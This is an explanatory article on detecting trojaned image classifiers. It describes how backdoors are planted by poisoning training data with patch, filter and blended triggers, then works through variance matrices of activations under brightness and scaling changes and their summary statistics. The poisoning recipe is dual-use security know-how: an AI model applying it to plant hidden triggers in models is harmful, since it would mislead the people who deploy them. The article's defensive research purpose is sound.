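# Detecting trojaned image classifiers from activation variance under brightness and scaling changes

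## What is a trojaned image classifier, and why does ordinary testing miss it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a set of traffic signs. The usual kind is a convolutional neural network, which learns the task from labelled example images. A trojaned classifier behaves normally on ordinary images but gives an output an attacker chose whenever an image contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. Many researchers call such classifiers "backdoored" instead. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built the now-standard example, a traffic-sign classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it has a sticker on it. They put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

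The name comes from computer security. In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) explain that a computer with a conventional trojan still works well while the hidden program runs in the background, and a trojaned network likewise keeps its accuracy on clean inputs. Training a large network takes data and computing power that many users lack, so they pay someone else to do it or download a finished network, which gives attackers an opportunity to insert a trojan. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) focus mainly on this situation, where the buyer receives the network but can see little or none of the training data.

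One possible way to check such a network for a trojan is to run it on ordinary images at several brightness levels and sizes and record how much its activations differ between settings. The results go in a table called a variance matrix. Measuring the network's accuracy on test images is much simpler, but it fails to detect the trojan because of how the trojan is inserted.

### Inside a convolutional network

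A neural network processes an image in layers of simple units. The number a unit outputs for a given image is its activation. Gu and colleagues write the activations of layer *i* as *a_i* = φ(*w_i* *a_{i−1}* + *b_i*). The layer multiplies the previous layer's activations (for the first layer, the pixel values) by weights *w*, adds constants *b* and applies a fixed function φ. In image networks, φ is commonly the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and constants to bring the network's outputs on the training images as close as possible to the given labels.

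Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the previous layer. The layer applies the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position. The activations from one filter form a grid called a feature map, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. A pooling layer then shrinks each feature map by replacing every small block of values with its average or maximum.

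Gu and colleagues used a small network to classify handwritten digits. Its input is a 28×28-pixel greyscale image. The first convolutional layer applies sixteen 5×5 filters to produce sixteen 24×24 feature maps, which pooling reduces to 12×12. The second has 32 filters and produces 32 maps of 8×8, which pooling reduces to 4×4. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit is connected to every unit in the previous layer. The first has 512 units and the second has ten, one for each digit. A softmax function then converts the ten outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The digit with the largest number is the network's answer, and that number is the confidence score.

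### Poisoning the training set

The most common way to plant a trojan is to poison the training data. The attacker copies some randomly chosen training images, stamps the trigger on the copies and labels them as the target class, the one the attacker wants the network to output. The attacker then adds the copies to the original training set, and training runs as usual. A network achieves the lowest error on this mixed set by recognising both the objects and the trigger, and letting the trigger override everything else in the picture.

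Gu and colleagues point out that this is a little surprising because the buyer normally specifies the network's architecture, so the attacker has to fit both the classifier and the trojan into the weights of one network. This rules out the obvious design, which adds a second network to detect the trigger and a final layer to switch the answer when it appears. In their digit experiments, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the attack succeeded for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over an honestly trained network and in some cases fell slightly, while no more than 0.09% of images with the trigger did not get the attacker's label.

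In the same experiments, the attack still worked when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set. An attacker with full control can also skip poisoning and edit the weights directly, or hide the behaviour in the architecture. Reese and colleagues consider architectural changes comparatively easy to find, because the buyer can compare the architecture with the published one.

Some trojans work on any image, and others only on images from chosen source classes. *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attacker makes the class-specific kind. Besides the relabelled copies, the attacker adds "cover samples" to the training set, which are images from other classes with the trigger added but their correct labels kept. The network then learns to ignore the trigger except on the source classes. This weakens the link between trigger and target and makes the trojan harder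 to detect.

Attack success rate measures how well a trojan works. It is the share of triggered images from the attacked classes that the network assigns to the target class.

### Patches and filters

Triggers differ in how much of the image they change. A patch trigger replaces a small region, like the sticker on the stop sign. A filter trigger changes the whole picture, as a sepia filter does in a photo app. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included both types in *image-classification-aug2020*, a public collection of 1,104 traffic-sign classifiers. The patches are polygons of 3 to 12 sides in a random colour, pasted onto the sign, and the filters imitate Instagram styles such as Gotham and Kelvin. For greyscale images, where a colour tint is impossible, Fu and colleagues use a negative filter that swaps light and dark. A blended trigger falls between a patch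 and a filter. It mixes a fixed pattern *t* faintly into the whole image, so that each new pixel is α*t* + (1 − α) times the old one, where α sets how visible the pattern is.

A patch writes the same pixels into every image, whereas a filter's changes depend on the original pixels. Many detectors assume that the trigger is a compact region and search for one that flips the network's answer. Reese and colleagues note that filter triggers break this assumption. Whole-image triggers are not rare. In *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) classify the triggers of 20 attacks by coverage, and 13 cover the whole image.

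### Trojans that turn a zero into a nine

Hossain and Oates (2023), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, trained 450 networks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The architecture was close to the one above, with the same numbers of filters and units. Half the networks were clean. The other half were trained to classify a "0" as a "9" when the image had the trigger, a white 4×4-pixel patch in the lower right corner that covered about 2% of the image.

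The clean networks averaged 99.02% accuracy and the trojaned ones 98.85%, a difference of 17 images on MNIST's usual test set of 10,000 digits. The attack success rate was 99.92%, so only about one stamped zero in 1,250 was not classified as a nine. Hossain and Oates write that they poisoned all the zeros, but clean zeros must have stayed in the training set too. If every training zero had carried the patch and the label "9", the network would never have learned to recognize a clean zero, and its accuracy would have dropped to around 90%, since zeros are about a tenth of the digits.

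A buyer could notice the missing 0.17 points only by comparing the network with a clean one of the same design and training, which the buyer does not have. Small differences in training easily change accuracy by more than this, so a trojaned network at 98.85% looks like a slightly less accurate clean one. For example, Gu and colleagues used nearly the same architecture as Hossain and Oates, but their clean digit network reached 99.5%, half a point above Hossain and Oates's clean average.

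The gap can be wider on harder tasks. In *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates (2024) repeated the experiment with 550 larger networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and poisoned 10% of each class's training images. The table compares their averages with the digit results and with results from the three traffic-sign networks that Gu and colleagues trained to classify stop signs carrying a trigger as speed-limit signs.

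| Task | Trigger | Accuracy without trojan | Accuracy with trojan | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 4×4 white patch | 99.02% | 98.85% | 99.92% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | white patch | 92.12% | 90.78% | 98.89% |
| US traffic signs | yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| US traffic signs | picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| US traffic signs | picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

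The bomb network lost almost three percentage points of accuracy, which a buyer with a good reference for comparison might question. The flower network was slightly more accurate than the clean one. In NIST's collection, accuracy doesn't show which networks have trojans, because half of them do and all of them score above 99%.

Ordinary testing misses the trojan because the test images come from the same source as the ordinary training images and none of them has the trigger. The test therefore measures only the behaviour that the attacker took care to preserve. Trying triggers at random is impractical. A 4×4 patch of pure black and white pixels can take 65,536 forms and sit in 625 positions on an MNIST image, which makes about 41 million candidates before counting grey levels, other sizes or filters. A network may respond to near misses, which would make the search somewhat easier. Detection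 is also limited in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant backdoors in some kinds of classifier that no efficient test will find. The practical aim is to catch trojans that attackers plant by ordinary means, such as poisoning.

### What the defender has to work with

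The defender, the person who checks a downloaded network, does not know the trigger, the target class or even whether there is a trojan, and usually cannot get the training data. But the defender has the network with all its weights, and so can feed in any image and read the activations at any layer. Researchers call this white-box access.

Most methods for inspecting a network before use also assume access to a small set of clean images, as Fu and colleagues observe. NIST supplies 10 or 20 per class with each network in its collection. But networks on model-selling platforms often come without images, and substitutes may be hard to collect for a task like diagnosing a rare disease. Fu and colleagues designed their own detector for such cases. A method that compares activations on ordinary pictures at different brightness levels and sizes can't be used there because it needs those pictures.

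In model-level detection, the defender decides whether a network has a trojan at all, giving one verdict per network, ideally before anyone relies on it. In input-level detection, the network is already in use, and the defender checks each incoming image for a trigger. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likens input-level detection to a firewall. Two well-known input-level methods, STRIP and SCALE-UP, alter each incoming image and flag it if the network's answer stays suspiciously constant. Results from one kind of detection don't necessarily carry over to the other, even though both may involve altering images and observing the network's response. A model-level detector with only clean images never has triggered images to examine, as an input-level detector does. Evidence that a trojaned network responds oddly to brightness changes in triggered images therefore does not by itself show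 that it responds oddly to the same changes in clean ones.

Model-level detection is also difficult because a network can perform badly without being trojaned. If a network consistently confuses two classes, the cause may be a trojan or just poor training. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and that the organisers trained their networks to high accuracy partly to keep detectors from just picking out the badly trained ones. Separating good networks from faulty ones is therefore not enough to show that a detector can find trojans.

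### Scoring a detector

A detector's true positive rate is the share of trojaned networks it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean networks it flags. In one trial in *TEN-GUARD*, Hossain and Oates ran a detector on 38 networks, of which 22 had trojans. It flagged 19 of the 22 trojaned networks and 3 of the 16 clean ones, for a true positive rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 19%.

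Most detectors produce a score, and their true-positive and false-positive rates rise or fall together as the user moves the threshold for raising an alarm. The ROC-AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. TrojAI first ranked its detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams then spent much of their time adjusting the confidence of their detectors' scores, and the programme changed to ROC-AUC.

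A detector with a good ROC-AUC can still be of little use in practice, because about half the networks in the usual test collections are trojaned, which is presumably not true of downloadable networks. If one network in a hundred had a trojan, a detector with the rates from the trial above would flag about 194 of 1,000 networks, and only about nine of those would actually have trojans.

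## How is a variance matrix built from a network's activations?

A classifier is invariant to brightness if dimming or brightening an image does not change how it is classified. *ML4ML* (Liao, Zhang and Chen, 2021) introduced the variance matrix to test networks for invariance to brightness, size and rotation. The title is short for "machine learning for machine learning", because a second model, the assessor, uses the matrices to evaluate the network. Liao and colleagues did not design the method to find trojans, but defenders usually have the white-box access and ordinary images it requires.

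### Transforming the images

The tester first chooses a range of brightness and size settings. Liao and colleagues multiplied each image's pixel values by 31 factors from 0.70 to 1.30 in steps of 0.02, which gives fifteen darker versions, the original and fifteen brighter ones. They used the same factors to shrink or enlarge the image. The tester builds separate matrices for brightness and size.

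The tester then applies every factor to every test image. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so one kind of change produces 310,000 versions.

### Reading and summarising the signals

The network processes each version once, and the tester records its activations at three positions. CONF is the softmax output, CONV-1 is the last convolutional layer, and CONV-2 is the one before it. Liao and colleagues included the convolutional layers because two networks with similar measurements at CONF can have very different matrices there. They also asked three machine-learning experts to label networks as invariant or not. One expert said that CONV-1 needed checking in case the invariance came only from the final layers.

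A convolutional layer outputs thousands of numbers per image, and the method reduces them to a single number, either their maximum or their mean. The table shows the size of this reduction for the small digit-recognition network of Gu and colleagues.

| Position | Numbers per image in the digit network | Summaries used |
|---|---|---|
| CONF | 10 | maximum |
| CONV-1 | 2,048 | maximum, mean |
| CONV-2 | 9,216 | maximum, mean |

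Each summary gives one matrix, so a network has five matrices for brightness and five for size. At CONF, the maximum is the confidence score. The mean would be useless there because ten softmax outputs that add up to 1 always average 0.1. The text of *ML4ML* mistakenly gives the formula for the maximum twice and omits the one for the mean. The paper's table of examples has both, and Liao's doctoral thesis, *Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (2024), which repeats the procedure, prints both formulas correctly.

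### Filling in the matrix

Let *f* be the chosen summary, *t_i*(*x*) the image *x* after transformation *i*, and *m* the number of test images. The entry for transformations *i* and *j* is

δ(*i*, *j*) = √( (1/*m*) Σ_k [ *f*(*t_i*(*x_k*)) − *f*(*t_j*(*x_k*)) ]² )

For each image, the tester squares the difference between the two summaries. The tester then averages these squares over all the images and takes the square root, which gives the root mean square of the differences.

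Suppose there are just two images and three brightness factors, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The maximum activation is 4, 5 and 6 for the first image and 2, 5 and 6 for the second. Between 0.7 and 1.0, the first image's maximum changes by 1 and the second's by 3, so the entry is √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.24. The full matrix is:

| Brightness factor | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.3** | 3.16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **1.0** | 2.24 | 0 | 1.00 |
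| **0.7** | 0 | 2.24 | 3.16 |

The diagonal is zero because each of its cells compares a setting with itself. It runs from bottom left to top right because Liao and colleagues order the rows like the vertical axis of a graph. The halves on either side of it are mirror images, since swapping *i* and *j* only changes the sign of each difference and squaring removes the sign. A 31×31 matrix has 961 cells. The 31 on the diagonal are zero, and the other 930 form 465 matching pairs. The assessor uses statistics of these values, such as their average and how smoothly they change from cell to cell.

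To fill the 465 distinct cells, the tester runs the network 31 times on each image, once per factor. Each pass gives the signals at all three positions. The tester stores five summaries per pass, or 155 numbers per image, and computes the cells from these by subtraction and averaging. For the whole CIFAR-10 test set, this means storing 1.55 million numbers, which take up about 6 megabytes at 32-bit precision.

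The name "variance matrix" fits because squaring every cell and averaging the results gives twice the variance of *f* across the 31 settings, averaged over the images. In the example above, both come to 3.56. They match because the mean squared difference between all pairs in a list of numbers is twice the list's variance, a fact used in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023). The matrix breaks the average down by pairs of settings, so it also shows where in the range the changes occur.

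### The link to correlation

Liao and colleagues also relate each entry to a correlation. Write *f_i* for the summary of an image under transformation *i*. The correlation ρ between *f_i* and *f_j* is 1 if, across the test images, one is an exact rising straight-line function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Expanding the square gives

δ² = E[*f_i*²] + E[*f_j*²] − 2E[*f_i* *f_j*]

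where E is the average over images. Now assume that the transformed images are identically distributed, so that *f_i* and *f_j* have the same mean μ and the same variance Var(*f*). The first two terms are then each Var(*f*) + μ², and E[*f_i* *f_j*] is ρVar(*f*) + μ². The μ² terms cancel, which leaves

δ²/2 = Var(*f*) · (1 − ρ)

Under this assumption, an entry is small when the same images have high activations at both settings.

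The assumption is plausible for small rotations to the left and right, but doubtful for brightness, because darker images have lower pixel values and there is no reason to expect the average activation to stay the same. *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2022) studies networks whose biases, the constants *b*, are all zero. In these networks, convolution, ReLU and pooling all preserve multiplication by a positive number, so an image 1.3 times as bright produces activations exactly 1.3 times as large. The correlation between activations at any two brightness levels is therefore 1, and the identity would give a matrix of zeros, but the entry for factors 0.7 and 1.3 is actually 0.6 times the root mean square of *f* on the original images. The matrix at CONF is not zero either, even though the network's answer never changes, because larger outputs before the softmax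 generally raise its confidence.

Most networks have biases, and many also use batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored average from a layer's signals and divides by a stored measure of their spread. Both stop activations from scaling in proportion to brightness. Geng and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and its accuracy fell from 67.62% to 19.86% when they cut the pixel values to a quarter. A version without biases stayed at 67.33%. A quarter is much darker than the 0.7 used for variance matrices, but the result shows that changing brightness can do much more to an ordinary network than rescale its activations.

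A version of the identity without the assumption is more useful for brightness. If *f_i* and *f_j* have means μ_i and μ_j and standard deviations σ_i and σ_j, then

δ² = (μ_i − μ_j)² + (σ_i − σ_j)² + 2σ_iσ_j(1 − ρ)

The first term measures the shift in the average signal, the second the change in its spread, and the third the loss of correlation. If a network responds in proportion to brightness, only the first two terms appear. A tester can compute all three from the stored summaries but can't separate them using δ alone.

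### How many images it takes

The entries are averages over a sample of images, and a defender may have few. Liao and colleagues argue from Hoeffding's inequality that modest samples are enough. The inequality limits how often an average of independent values from a fixed range will be far from the true average. If *f*⁺ is the largest possible difference between two summaries, the chance that the measured δ² is wrong by ε or more is at most

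2 exp(−2*m*ε² / (*f*⁺)⁴)

*ML4ML* prints (*f*⁺)² here, but the averaged values are already squares, so the exponent should be 4. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of images *m* grows.

For a ten-class network at CONF, the confidence score lies between 0.1 and 1, so *f*⁺ is 0.9. With 10,000 images, the chance of an error of 0.02 or more in δ² is about 1 in 100,000. But an error of 0.02 can be much larger than δ² itself. In one normally trained network in *ML4ML*, the brightness matrix at CONF had an average entry of 0.04, which makes δ² about 0.0016. The inequality would require about 47 million images to guarantee an estimate of a value this small to within 10%, with 95% certainty. The inequality allows for the worst possible distribution of differences, so any argument that small samples are enough has to be based on measurements.

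Liao and colleagues recomputed the matrices with 10% to 100% of the test images, and most changed little. The average entry at CONF went from 0.041 to 0.040 for brightness and from 0.137 to 0.139 for size. The exception was the maximum at CONV-1 under brightness changes, whose average entry fell from 0.045 with 10% of the images to 0.026 with all of them. A maximum depends on a single activation, so a few unusual images can easily affect it.

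A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test set is still 1,000 images. NIST supplies 10 or 20 images per class, so a defender with a ten-class network would have 100 or 200. Quiroga and colleagues tested much smaller samples with a related measure, the variance of each activation across transformations divided by its variance across images. With only 24 images and 24 transformations, the result was within 10.6% of the value from 2,304 images and 2,304 transformations. But their measure averages over many transformations, so single cells of a matrix are probably noisier.

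The argument fails when a few activations are extreme. Hoeffding's inequality requires the differences to be bounded, or at least to have a distribution whose tails fall off as fast as those of a bell curve. Liao and colleagues found that some networks trained on only eight images at a time did not meet this condition. A few test images produced activations far outside the normal range, and the matrices showed abrupt jumps between neighbouring cells. When the researchers removed those images, the matrices became smooth again.

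A few images can have a large effect on an entry because the differences are squared. Suppose an entry is 0.5 across 10,000 images, and one image's difference changes to 100. That image adds about 1 to δ², which raises the entry to about 1.12. The affected networks still classified at least 85% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, including all the images that caused the problem, though with an average confidence of only about 0.23. A jagged matrix can therefore come from a numerical fault in a clean network, so a defender should check whether the jaggedness disappears when a handful of images are left out.

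### What one number per layer leaves out

Reducing a layer to its maximum or mean discards which units were active and where in the image. If brightening an image turns off the most active unit and another unit reaches the same level, the maximum does not change. Changes that cancel out do not affect the mean, and changes confined to a few units have little effect on it. In the digit network, a change of 10 in one CONV-1 activation moves the mean by only 0.005. At CONF, the maximum does not show which class the confidence belongs to. If a network gives "cat" 90% confidence at one brightness and "dog" 90% at another, the difference between the maximums is zero. This is a problem for trojan detection because an attack's main effect is to change the class.

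Quiroga and colleagues avoid the cancellation by calculating the variance of each activation first and then averaging the variances, so a rise in one unit cannot offset a fall in another. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) describes another option, the mean squared difference between all of a layer's activations for two versions of an image.

Both alternatives have a drawback when the image is resized. Enlarging an image moves its edges, so the activations they cause move to other places in the feature map. A position-by-position comparison then shows a large change, even if the activations move exactly with the object. The maximum ignores position, and the mean is less affected than a position-by-position comparison. Liao and colleagues' framework allows more complex difference functions, but their experiments used only the two simple ones.

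A more serious problem is probably that the variance matrix is not normalised. Quiroga and colleagues divide by the variance across images because the raw variance depends on the units of the activations, which differ between layers and networks. The 2019 paper likewise compares the change in an image's activations with the differences between separate images. In a network with ReLU, one can double all the weights and biases of a convolutional layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to its output. The network's answers stay the same, but every entry in the doubled layer's matrix doubles. Large entries at CONV-1 or CONV-2 are therefore not suspicious in themselves, and comparing their absolute size makes most sense between networks of the same design and similar training.

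### Marks left by the transformations

Some patterns in a matrix come from the image processing, often from brightening. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so multiplying them by 1.3 pushes everything above 196 past the upper limit. Software that clips these values sets them to 255, which erases detail in bright areas, whereas darkening doesn't push any values past a limit. The effect would be extreme for MNIST digits, whose strokes are mostly close to white on a black background. Brightening them changes little except the grey edges, so all the cells that compare two factors above 1 would be close to zero, while the cells for darker images would not.

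Liao and colleagues show a brightness matrix whose darker and brighter halves look different, and suggest that the network may behave differently in the two ranges. Clipping could produce the same pattern. Some asymmetry also seems to be normal. At CONF, their asymmetry statistic was 0.24 for a normally trained network under brightness changes and 0.19 for another under size changes, but only 0.03 for a third under rotation.

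Resizing an image causes problems at the borders if the network needs a fixed input size. An image shrunk to 0.7 of its width and height covers 49% of the original area, and the software has to fill the other 51%. A plain black border adds sharp edges and can raise the maximum activation. Quiroga and colleagues fill the space with reflections of the image to keep the pixel distribution as close as possible to the original. Enlarging an image to 1.3 times its width and height crops 41% of it. Quiroga and colleagues stopped at 1.25 because larger factors tended to cut off important parts of the object. The three largest factors in *ML4ML* exceed 1.25.

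Resizing can also make neighbouring cells uneven. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a barely noticeable change in an image's size or position can sharply change modern networks' predictions. They attribute this to aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely. Layers that shrink the feature maps keep too few points to represent fine detail, so a slight shift in the image changes the values they output.

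A 2% scaling step changes the width of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image by only 0.64 pixels. If the software rounds to whole pixels, the 31 scaling factors produce only 21 different sizes. For example, factors 0.74 and 0.76 both give a width of 24 pixels, so the two images are identical and their entry in the variance matrix is zero, while the entry for 0.72 and 0.74 compares images of different sizes. This rounding would create a staircase pattern in the matrix of any network, trojaned or clean.

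## What do the mean, gradient, discontinuity and asymmetry of the matrix measure?

The ten variance matrices for one network contain 4,650 distinct cells. Liao and colleagues had only 600 networks for training and testing their assessors, so they reduced each matrix to 16 statistics instead of using the raw cells. The mean measures how large the entries are, and the gradient measures how steadily they grow away from the diagonal. Discontinuity and asymmetry measure whether the network responds the same way across the whole range of settings.

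### The formulas

The settings are numbered from 0, the darkest or smallest, to *n*, the brightest or largest. With 31 settings, *n* is 30. The two halves of the matrix are mirror images, so these four statistics use only the cells with *i* > *j*, which lie above and to the left of the diagonal.

The mean is the average of these cells:

mean = 2 / (*n*(*n* + 1)) · Σ_{i>j} δ(*i*, *j*)

The mean measures the network's overall sensitivity to the brightness or scaling change. If the mean at CONF is 0.04, the confidence score typically differs by about four percentage points between two settings.

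The gradient is based on steps, the differences between a cell and its neighbour one place further from the diagonal. Steps go in three directions: left along a row (*h*), up a column (*v*), and diagonally up and to the left (*d*). For each direction, the tester divides the mean of the steps by their standard deviation, and then averages the three ratios:

gradient = (mean_h/sd_h + mean_v/sd_v + mean_d/sd_d) / 3

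The result is high when nearly all the steps are positive and similar in size, and close to zero when they are erratic or cancel out. Before computing the steps, Liao and colleagues replace each zero on the diagonal with the average of its neighbours. Without this replacement, a matrix whose entries grew evenly would have identical steps in each direction, and the formula would divide by zero.

Discontinuity compares cells at the same distance from the diagonal. These cells all compare settings that are the same number of places apart, such as 0.70 with 0.80 and 1.20 with 1.30. If μ_r is the average of the cells that are *r* places from the diagonal, then

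discontinuity = (1/mean) · Σ_r Σ_j [δ(*j* + *r*, *j*) − μ_r]²

The discontinuity is zero if a given change in brightness has the same effect everywhere in the range. The name is slightly misleading, because the value also rises if the effect gets stronger gradually.

Asymmetry reflects the matrix about its second diagonal, which runs from top left to bottom right, and adds up the mismatches:

asymmetry = (1/mean) · Σ_{i>j} |δ(*i*, *j*) − δ(*n* − *j*, *n* − *i*)|

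The reflection swaps darkening and brightening. For example, it pairs the cell for 0.7 and 0.9 with the cell for 1.1 and 1.3. Asymmetry is therefore high when a network responds differently to darker and brighter images. Paired cells are equally far from the diagonal, so a matrix with zero discontinuity also has zero asymmetry, but a matrix with zero asymmetry can still have nonzero discontinuity.

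Eight of the other twelve statistics describe the steps. Six are the means and standard deviations that go into the gradient, and two are standard deviations calculated row by row or column by column. The remaining four are:

- the squared mean, which is half the average squared entry, or the variance of the summary across settings
- the standard deviation of the cells
- the share of cells above 0.15
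- the sensitivity, which is the mean squared change in the cells when the tester uses only 90% of the images

Some of these measures depend on the scale of the activations, which is arbitrary in a convolutional layer. Doubling a layer's activations doubles the mean and quadruples the squared mean. The gradient and asymmetry stay the same because they are ratios of quantities that double together. Discontinuity doubles because it divides squared differences by an unsquared mean. The 0.15 threshold makes sense at CONF, where it means 15 percentage points of confidence, but has no fixed meaning elsewhere. Two normally trained networks of the same design had average entries of 0.026 under brightness changes and 0.934 under rotation at CONV-1, so the threshold is far above one average and far below the other.

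### A worked example

Suppose a tester shows one image to two networks at brightness factors 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. In the first network, the maximum activations are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. In the second, they are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.8, so the last increase in brightness has six times the effect of each earlier one. With only one image, each matrix entry is the difference between two activations.

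| Brightness factors compared | Steady network | Network with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 and 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 and 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 and 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The steady network's entries add up to 1.0, which gives a mean of 0.167. Entries for factors that are equally far apart are identical, so discontinuity and asymmetry are both zero.

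The jump raises the mean to 0.417. The three entries for neighbouring factors are now 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. Their average is 0.267, and their squared deviations from it add up to 0.167. The two entries for factors two places apart, 0.2 and 0.7, add another 0.125. Dividing the total of 0.292 by the mean gives a discontinuity of 0.70. For the asymmetry, the 0.1 for the two darkest factors is paired with the 0.6 for the two brightest, and the 0.2 with the 0.7. Both differences are 0.5, and each is counted twice because the sum includes both cells of a pair. Dividing the total of 2.0 by the mean gives an asymmetry of 4.8.

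In the steady network, three of the horizontal steps are 0.1 and the other three are zero because of the filled-in diagonal. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the ratio is 1.0. In the network with the jump, the large entry also raises two of the filled-in diagonal cells. The horizontal steps become 0, 0.1, −0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. Their mean is 0.008 and their standard deviation is 0.124, so the ratio falls to about 0.07.

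| Statistic | Steady network | Network with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.167 | 0.417 |
| Discontinuity | 0 | 0.70 |
| Asymmetry | 0 | 4.8 |
| Gradient, horizontal part | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| Gradient, vertical part | 1.0 | 1.01 |
| Gradient, diagonal part | 2.83 | 1.56 |
| Gradient, overall | 1.61 | 0.88 |

The vertical part hardly changes. The steps along a row add up to the difference between its two ends, so the average horizontal step depends only on the diagonal and the cells that involve the darkest setting. Likewise, the average vertical step depends only on the diagonal and the cells that involve the brightest setting. If the jump came at the dark end instead, the horizontal and vertical parts would swap values, but the mean, discontinuity, asymmetry and overall gradient would stay the same. These four statistics can therefore show that a response is lopsided, but an assessor needs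 the separate horizontal and vertical statistics to find out which side it is on.

The discontinuity and asymmetry in this example are not comparable with the values that Liao and colleagues report. The printed formulas sum over cells, so their results grow with the number of settings, but the published asymmetries look more like averages. For example, the normal network has an asymmetry of 0.24 at CONF under brightness changes. If that were a sum over 465 cells, the average mismatch would be 0.05% of the mean entry, which is implausibly small, compared with about 24% if it were an average.

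### A baseline for brightness

The steady network is also a useful model of how real networks should behave. If no unit in a ReLU network switches on or off as the image gets brighter, the entries in its convolutional layers grow exactly in proportion to the difference in brightness. This result is derived from known properties of these networks rather than measured.

It relies on a property reviewed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018). A network made of convolutional, fully connected and pooling layers with ReLU divides the space of possible images into regions. Within one region, every signal before the softmax has the form *Vx* + *a*, where *x* is the image and *V* and *a* are fixed. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes these regions by their activation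 patterns, so two images are in the same region if the same units are on for both.

Multiplying the image by a brightness factor *s* turns the signal into *s*(*Vx*) + *a*, which is a straight line in *s*. The mean of a layer is then also a straight line, and so is its maximum, as long as the same unit stays highest. The summary for image *k* is therefore α_k + β_k *s*, with its own constant and slope. In the difference between two settings the constant cancels, which leaves β_k(*s_i* − *s_j*). Putting this into the formula for the matrix gives

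δ(*i*, *j*) = |*s_i* − *s_j*| · √( (1/*m*) Σ_k β_k² )

The square root is the same for every cell. Since the brightness factors are evenly spaced, all cells at the same distance from the diagonal are equal, so discontinuity and asymmetry are zero. The images can have different slopes and lie in different regions, as long as each image stays in its own region for brightness factors from 0.7 to 1.3. Batch normalisation doesn't affect the argument, because it shifts and scales by fixed numbers once the network is trained.

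If either statistic is above zero in a convolutional layer, the line must bend for at least some images. *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) traces each bend, or breakpoint, to a ReLU unit that switches on or off when its input changes sign. Clipped pixels and changes in which unit has the maximum also cause bends.

At brightness factor *s*, a unit in the first layer receives *s*(*w*·*x*) + *b*, which changes sign at *s* = −*b*/(*w*·*x*). If *w*·*x* is 2 and the bias *b* is −1.8, the unit is off below a brightness factor of 0.9 and on above it. Only units whose bias has the opposite sign to *w*·*x* and is between 0.7 and 1.3 times as large switch within the tested range. Without biases, no unit would switch, so the zero-bias networks of Geng and colleagues respond in exact proportion to brightness. In such a network, the flat boundaries between regions all pass through the completely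 black image. Changing the brightness moves an image along a line through that same point, so the image never crosses a boundary.

Some switching is likely in ordinary networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) argues that the number of regions along a line through the input space typically grows no faster than the line's length times the number of units. This number is small compared with the number of possible on-off patterns, but it can still be large. Gu and colleagues' small digit network has 11,264 units in its two convolutional layers. If only 1% of them switched between 0.7 and 1.3, each image would have more than 100 breakpoints.

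Most of these breakpoints would have little effect on the matrix, because neither the mean nor the maximum is sensitive to most single units. Bends in different images can also cancel. Suppose one image has activations of 0, 0 and 1 at three brightness levels and another has 0, 1 and 1. Both responses bend, but discontinuity and asymmetry are zero because both entries for neighbouring levels are √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The bends show up only in the entry for the two extremes, which is 1 instead of the 1.41 expected from proportional growth. Discontinuity and asymmetry therefore respond to switching that affects many images at similar brightness levels, or a few images very strongly. To affect these statistics in the convolutional layers, a trojan would have to change this kind of switching.

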